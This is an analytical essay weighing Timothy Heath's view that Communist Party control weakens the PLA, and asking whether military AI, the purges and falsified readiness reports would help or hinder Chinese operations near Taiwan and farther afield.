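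Prestige is a weaker explanation for some of China's military preparations. China has more than doubled the number of hardened shelters at its airfields, which are unlikely to impress many citizens, and has reorganized its reserves around the support jobs that a modern force needs in combat. Andrew Erickson of the US Naval War College made a broader version of this objection in a news report carried by Egypt Independent in February 2025, saying there were "much easier, cheaper, lower-risk ways to maximize party security." Drew Thompson, a researcher in Singapore, agreed with Heath on the importance of propaganda but still thought that China could start a war and fight it.

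The two also disagree about the PLA's patrols and exercises around Taiwan and in the South China Sea. Heath's RAND paper describes them as an easy way to win public support without combat. Tirk says they also serve as training, and quotes the Chinese phrase "use the enemy to train the troops." Crews learn the waters and watch how Taiwanese forces respond, while commanders practice joint operations. The PLA also used a friendly exercise in Tanzania in 2024 to test whether it could move and supply a battalion-sized force over a long distance with its own ships and aircraft.

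Tirk is persuasive here. Heath treats non-war missions largely as time taken from preparing for war, but a patrol that impresses television viewers at home can also teach its crew something. So the claim that modernization has left the PLA's purpose unchanged is only partly right. The PLA still puts the Party first, but the Party now also wants a force that can fight a major war.

### From weapons to fighting power

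Heath's conclusion that good weapons don't guarantee good fighting is the easiest part of his argument to accept. China's Qing dynasty lost to Japan in 1894–1895 despite having better warships, and Russia failed to overrun Ukraine quickly in 2022. Tirk doesn't claim that the PLA is ready either. In January 2026 Xi removed Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the CMC, and Liu Zhenli, who ran its Joint Staff Department. Tirk expects these and other purges to make large joint operations harder to lead, but not to disrupt front-line units much.

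The PLA also has weaknesses that its political commissars don't cause. Mark Cozad and Jennie Wenger of RAND, whose work Air & Space Forces Magazine also describes, found that the PLA struggles to recruit top graduates. They think China's authoritarian society makes it hard to produce officers who will improvise. Abolishing the Party committees wouldn't solve either problem quickly.

Heath qualifies his conclusion. He thinks the PLA could probably subdue Taiwan if it didn't also have to fight the United States. He accepts that China's land-based missiles would endanger American forces near the island whoever operated them, and that China might win an opening clash there. He is confident in the United States because he expects such a war to spread around the world and last for years. If it stayed near Taiwan and ended after a few weeks, the weaknesses he describes would matter less.

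Heath's co-written work leaves the PLA's future more open. In *Political Legitimacy and the People's Liberation Army*, Heath, Wang and Zheng (2025) describe a military that is becoming more professional while remaining cautious about combat, and they say it could become a peer of the US military.

### What would change the assessment

In Lawfare, Heath writes that if Beijing decided to build a warfighting military, he would expect it to demote or abolish the commissars, restrict the Party committees, cut indoctrination, promote on merit and reward initiative. It would probably also provoke a small clash with a neighbor to test the results.

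Tirk reports some change in promotions, where new criteria give military competence and joint experience the same weight as political reliability. Party control, however, has tightened. Heath notes in his RAND paper that recent regulations on political work strengthened the leadership of the CMC and the Party committees. But his list is demanding, and a PLA with better-trained commissars and more realistic exercises could become considerably more dangerous without meeting most of it.

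Heath doesn't expect Beijing to loosen its political control of the PLA, because a capable army with little loyalty to the Party could turn against it. He thinks nuclear weapons are an easier way to deter an American attack, since the PLA wouldn't have to change how it promotes officers or makes decisions. China doubled its nuclear arsenal in five years, and the US government expects it to have 1,000 warheads by 2030. Heath argues that Saddam Hussein would have been safer with a nuclear bomb than with a better army. Protected by its own arsenal, China could arm America's enemies instead of fighting America directly.

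The nuclear buildup fits Heath's account, but it also fits Tirk's. A larger arsenal could help keep American forces away while China attacked Taiwan, and Tirk counts deterring American intervention among the 2027 goals. Heath's explanation would be more convincing if Beijing had slowed its conventional buildup as it added warheads, but the barges and airfield shelters suggest it is pursuing both buildups.

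## Whether the PLA can deliver what its AI doctrine promises

Heath has not applied his argument to AI. He doesn't discuss it in his RAND paper or his Lawfare article, and it didn't come up in a 45-minute conversation about the paper on the podcast Secrets and Spies in 2025. The idea that Party control would also hold back intelligentized warfare is therefore an inference from his work, though an easy one to draw. Heath told the podcast's hosts that a Chinese commander needs approval from a commissar and a Party committee for "almost every decision," and that hardware "doesn't tell the whole story." If good missiles are not enough to make a missile force effective, good targeting software may not be enough either.

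### What faster analysis would change

In an example with invented figures, a unit needs 10 minutes to sense a target, 20 to analyze the data and 30 to approve an attack, or 60 in all. If AI cuts the analysis to one minute, the cycle still takes 41. The analysis is 20 times faster, but the whole cycle is less than a third shorter. Even if sensing and analysis took no time, the unit would still need 30 minutes to approve the attack.

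It is unclear how much of this delay the Party causes. Heath gives no figure for how long Chinese commanders wait for approval, and they may act alone in an emergency. American commanders also need approval for many strikes. If checking that the target is an enemy warship takes 25 of the 30 minutes, abolishing the Party committee would save only five.

The calculation also assumes that AI does not change how long approval takes, but it may. A committee that distrusts the software might tell the staff to check its work by hand. If approval then took 45 minutes, the cycle would last 56, and almost all the time saved would be lost. A more confident committee could meet before the battle and approve a list of targets, leaving the commander two minutes' work when one appears. That would cut the cycle to 13 minutes with the Party still approving the targets, but only for targets the committee had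 anticipated.

AI could also move the decision to a distant headquarters. An officer there who can see what the unit sees might approve the attack in five minutes, bringing the total to 16 minutes, without consulting the unit's commissar or committee. But headquarters would oversee many units. If 12 requests arrived at once and one officer handled them in turn, the last unit would wait an hour for an answer, twice as long as under the old system.

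### Could AI make up for officers Xi doesn't trust?

One can extend Heath's argument in two opposite directions. Party control may keep the PLA from using AI's speed. Heath writes that the PLA resists delegating authority and gives commanders little incentive to show initiative. An officer in such a force may get a recommendation from AI within a minute, then wait for the commissar to agree before acting on it. Alternatively, AI may suit a centralized force particularly well, because it lets leaders direct units closely without trusting the officers in charge. Heath treats centralization as a weakness partly because it slows decisions, and that objection would be much weaker if software removed most of the delay.

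Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul studied thousands of Chinese military procurement requests and reported in *Foreign Affairs* in March 2026 that the PLA was prototyping AI for targeting, cyber operations, undersea tracking and decision support. In their view, China's leaders do not fully trust the chain of command and may want decision-support software to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps.

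Jaehwan Lim (2026) discusses their argument in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* and doubts that the substitution would work. Lim, a professor at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo (not the Singaporean major quoted earlier), sees Xi's purges and the PLA's turn to AI as products of the same distrust.

The purges have left gaps. Of the six generals who joined the CMC in 2022, only one remains, and he has spent his career on discipline and personnel rather than operations, according to *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. When Lim wrote in August 2026, nobody had replaced Liu Zhenli as head of the Joint Staff Department, which plans operations. By one estimate, barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts had permanent occupants.

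Lim's first reason for doubt is that the PLA has never publicly accepted AI as a substitute for commanders. Lim ran keyword searches on more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026. The number of articles stating that a human commander keeps the final decision rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, proportionally faster than the number on AI in general, which rose from 967 to 2,513. The newspaper's writers usually defend human command on professional grounds, arguing that only a person can bear responsibility for war.

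This is good evidence of the official line, though Lim accepts that the count can't show what officers privately think. The line is not much of an obstacle to Xi, who can change it because the *PLA Daily* belongs to the CMC. It also requires a human to decide without specifying which one, so a general at headquarters who uses AI to direct distant brigades satisfies it as well as a brigade commander does.

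The purges create a more practical problem for centralized command. If AI passes more decisions upward, the people at the top need to be good at making them, and Xi has just removed the last two CMC members with much operational experience. Centralization also makes units depend on their links to headquarters. *Peace Disease*, a CSIS report published in November (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman 2026), recommends that American forces attack the PLA's networks in wartime to create uncertainty and set commissars and commanders against each other. A brigade used to waiting for orders would struggle to carry on alone if they stopped coming.

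### Frightened officers and bad data

Lim's second reason is more convincing. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have good reason to exaggerate how ready their units are. Software that advises commanders may draw on these officers' reports, and it will then repeat the exaggerations and make them look objective. If a brigade reports that 90 of its missile launchers work when only 60 do, a planning program would assign it 50% more missions than it could carry out.

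FPRI, an American think tank, made a similar argument in March 2025 in *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy*, its analysis of how Chinese intelligence officers slant their reports to suit their leaders. Neither Lim nor FPRI identifies a Chinese system that has gone wrong in this way.

China's leaders know about the false reports. Disciplinary regulations the CMC issued at the end of 2025 warn against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results." *PLA Daily* writers know that AI needs good data, and 77 articles in 2025 linked the two. But Lim found none suggesting that officers who lie under political pressure might corrupt the military's AI. The writers may have missed the connection, or they may be unable to publish it because it would implicate Xi's campaign. Lim points out that in either case the PLA can't work on the problem in its own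 press. It could still do so in private.

Software might even expose some of the lies. A program that compares mileage and fuel records ought to flag a brigade that claims a month of hard driving but has burned only a week's worth of fuel. To avoid this, the brigade's officers would have to falsify the fuel records as well. Some may already do so, since Jones and colleagues list fabricated logistics and maintenance books among the possible effects of corruption in the PLA.

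False reports do far less harm to AI that works from sensors. As Lim notes, a program that picks out targets in images or tracks objects underwater has little need for readiness reports. False reports would therefore mainly harm the software that is supposed to make up for poor commanders.

### Do Chinese theorists expect too much?

Takagi, the Japanese colonel who surveyed the *PLA Daily*, asked in January 2025 whether the PLA was overestimating AI. Of the roughly 370 articles he examined from 2023, 132 referred to intelligentization. He counted 40 on military decision-making, more than on any other main use. Some authors expect AI to take over this work in three phases. It would first help commanders think, for example by finding similar cases in past wars. Later it would draft entire operational plans, and eventually it would dominate decisions throughout the battle. This goes well beyond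 the line Lim describes, so the *PLA Daily*'s editors evidently leave some room for speculation.

The arguments for the final phase are weak. One is that AI has outscored 90 percent of candidates on the American bar exam and may therefore surpass most commanders too. Another relies on AlphaZero, a program that mastered the board game Go by playing only against itself. That method works for Go because the game has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a computer can play millions of perfectly realistic games. Nobody can write down the rules of a war with the United States, so a program can't practice for one in the same way.

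Takagi concludes that the PLA knows AI's limits well and is betting on it anyway. Its theorists expect AI to bring new forms of war in which many of today's problems no longer matter. One compares those problems to the horse manure that piled up in London's streets until cars replaced carriages. Takagi compares these theorists to Giulio Douhet, an Italian strategist of the 1920s who thought aircraft alone could break an enemy's will by bombing its cities. In the Second World War, no country surrendered because of strategic bombing alone, and defenders developed radar and antiaircraft guns.

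AI has improved enormously since 2023, and some of the limits that worried these authors have probably gone. But better technology doesn't by itself make the case for intelligentized warfare. Bombers also improved enormously after the 1920s, and Douhet's theory still failed, partly because the other side improved too. Takagi's comparison only counts against the most ambitious theorists, however. Air power became essential without winning wars by itself, and the PLA could likewise gain a lot from AI without inventing a new form of war.

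### Research, fielded systems and skill

Militaries don't always field the technologies they research, or use them well once fielded. The recent evidence on Chinese military AI is strongest on research and weakest on how well the PLA can use it.

Baptista (2026) reported on July 31, in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, that Chinese military researchers have used outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train Chinese AI systems for defense. The report is based on a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents. Training on a stronger model's answers can save some of the work of producing training material, so it may help Chinese engineers catch up faster. But the papers and patents are evidence of research and don't show that any unit has these systems. Heath's argument would also hold even if Chinese models matched American ones,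 because his doubts are about the people who would use them.

In *New Products Show China's Quest to Automate Battle*, Singer and Graham (2025) describe something closer to a fielded system. In a PLA exercise, the Intelligent Precision Strike System, made by the Chinese arms company Norinco, sent out drones, used their live data to track targets, plan strikes and distribute firing information, and carried out follow-up strikes. The exercise covered most of the kill chain and shows that troops have at least tried the product. However, many PLA exercises are scripted, and an enemy who jams the drones would be a harder test.

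*China's Surging AI-Fueled 'Kill Web' Battle Networks* (Trevithick, 2026) reports remarks Senator Mike Rounds made at the Reagan National Defense Forum in early December 2026. Rounds said China was building its own version of the Joint Fires Network, an American project for connecting sensors and weapons, and that AI was entering the Chinese network "at a lot faster pace than we could have imagined."

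Rounds sits on the Senate's armed services and intelligence committees and has probably seen classified evidence, so his statement is worth taking seriously as a sign that China is putting AI into operational systems. But he did not say which units have the network or how it performs, and his remarks are not evidence that the PLA can use it skillfully. According to NBR's *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs*, outsiders lack the systematic, reliable information needed to measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces.

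Jones and two colleagues offer the most direct evidence about the PLA's skill. For their November 2026 report, they interviewed military personnel from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan who had dealt directly with the PLA. They found that it had become more competent in almost every area. But they expect that in a major war it would still struggle with dual command, joint operations and "dynamic targeting," which means quickly finding, attacking and assessing targets that nobody planned for. Chinese theorists hope AI will speed up this kind of work.

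The interviews are limited because foreign crews meet the PLA in peacetime, when neither side shows everything it can do. Jones and colleagues also set out to find weaknesses because they thought other analysts concentrated on strengths. Their findings are compatible with what Rounds said, since the PLA may well have a new targeting network that its officers have not yet learned to use under pressure.

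### Near Taiwan and far from China

Heath's doubts matter most for operations far from China. In Lawfare, Heath writes that China's only overseas military base is in Djibouti, so its forces elsewhere would have to fight from the sea, exposed to American submarines and to strikes from allied bases. A Chinese commander in the Indian Ocean would have to coordinate ships, aircraft and supplies in situations that no committee had foreseen, perhaps with poor communications. He would need initiative and honest reports from his captains, and the PLA's political system discourages both. AI could help him plan, but it couldn't make up for a lack of harbors or tankers. Jones and colleagues likewise expect China to struggle to supply distant operations, and call submarine and anti-submarine warfare the Chinese navy's "Achilles heel."

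Heath's doubts matter least for missile strikes near Taiwan, where he concedes that China's thousands of anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles would be dangerous whoever operated them.

This would be roughly right for missiles aimed at an airfield. Runways don't move, so planners can look up the coordinates years ahead, and a Party committee has plenty of time to approve the targets. AI therefore adds little to such an attack.

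But ships and aircraft move, and Trevithick observes that finding a target for a missile is a separate problem from giving it a long range. To hit an aircraft carrier hundreds or even thousands of miles away, a military has to locate it, track it, and in some cases send the missile corrections after launch. A country that bought the same missiles without the satellites and data links, and the people to run them, would mostly miss.

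Heath's concession is therefore hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. Either the PLA can do all this while under attack, in which case at least one part of it fights well despite the commissars, or he has conceded too much. AI makes it more likely that the PLA can, because the work depends mainly on sensors, which false reports hardly affect, and the Party can decide in advance which kinds of ship to attack. Despite the purges, the Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, was also one of only two theater commands led by a full general in August 2026, according to Lim.

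So AI would probably help the PLA most where Heath already thinks the PLA is dangerous, and least in the long, worldwide war he expects. An invasion of Taiwan would be close to home but still hard to coordinate, because ships, aircraft, missile units and landing troops would have to work together for weeks. If American forces were sinking the transports, Chinese commanders would have to keep rerouting ships and changing landing plans, and a slow Party committee could do as much harm there as in the Indian Ocean.
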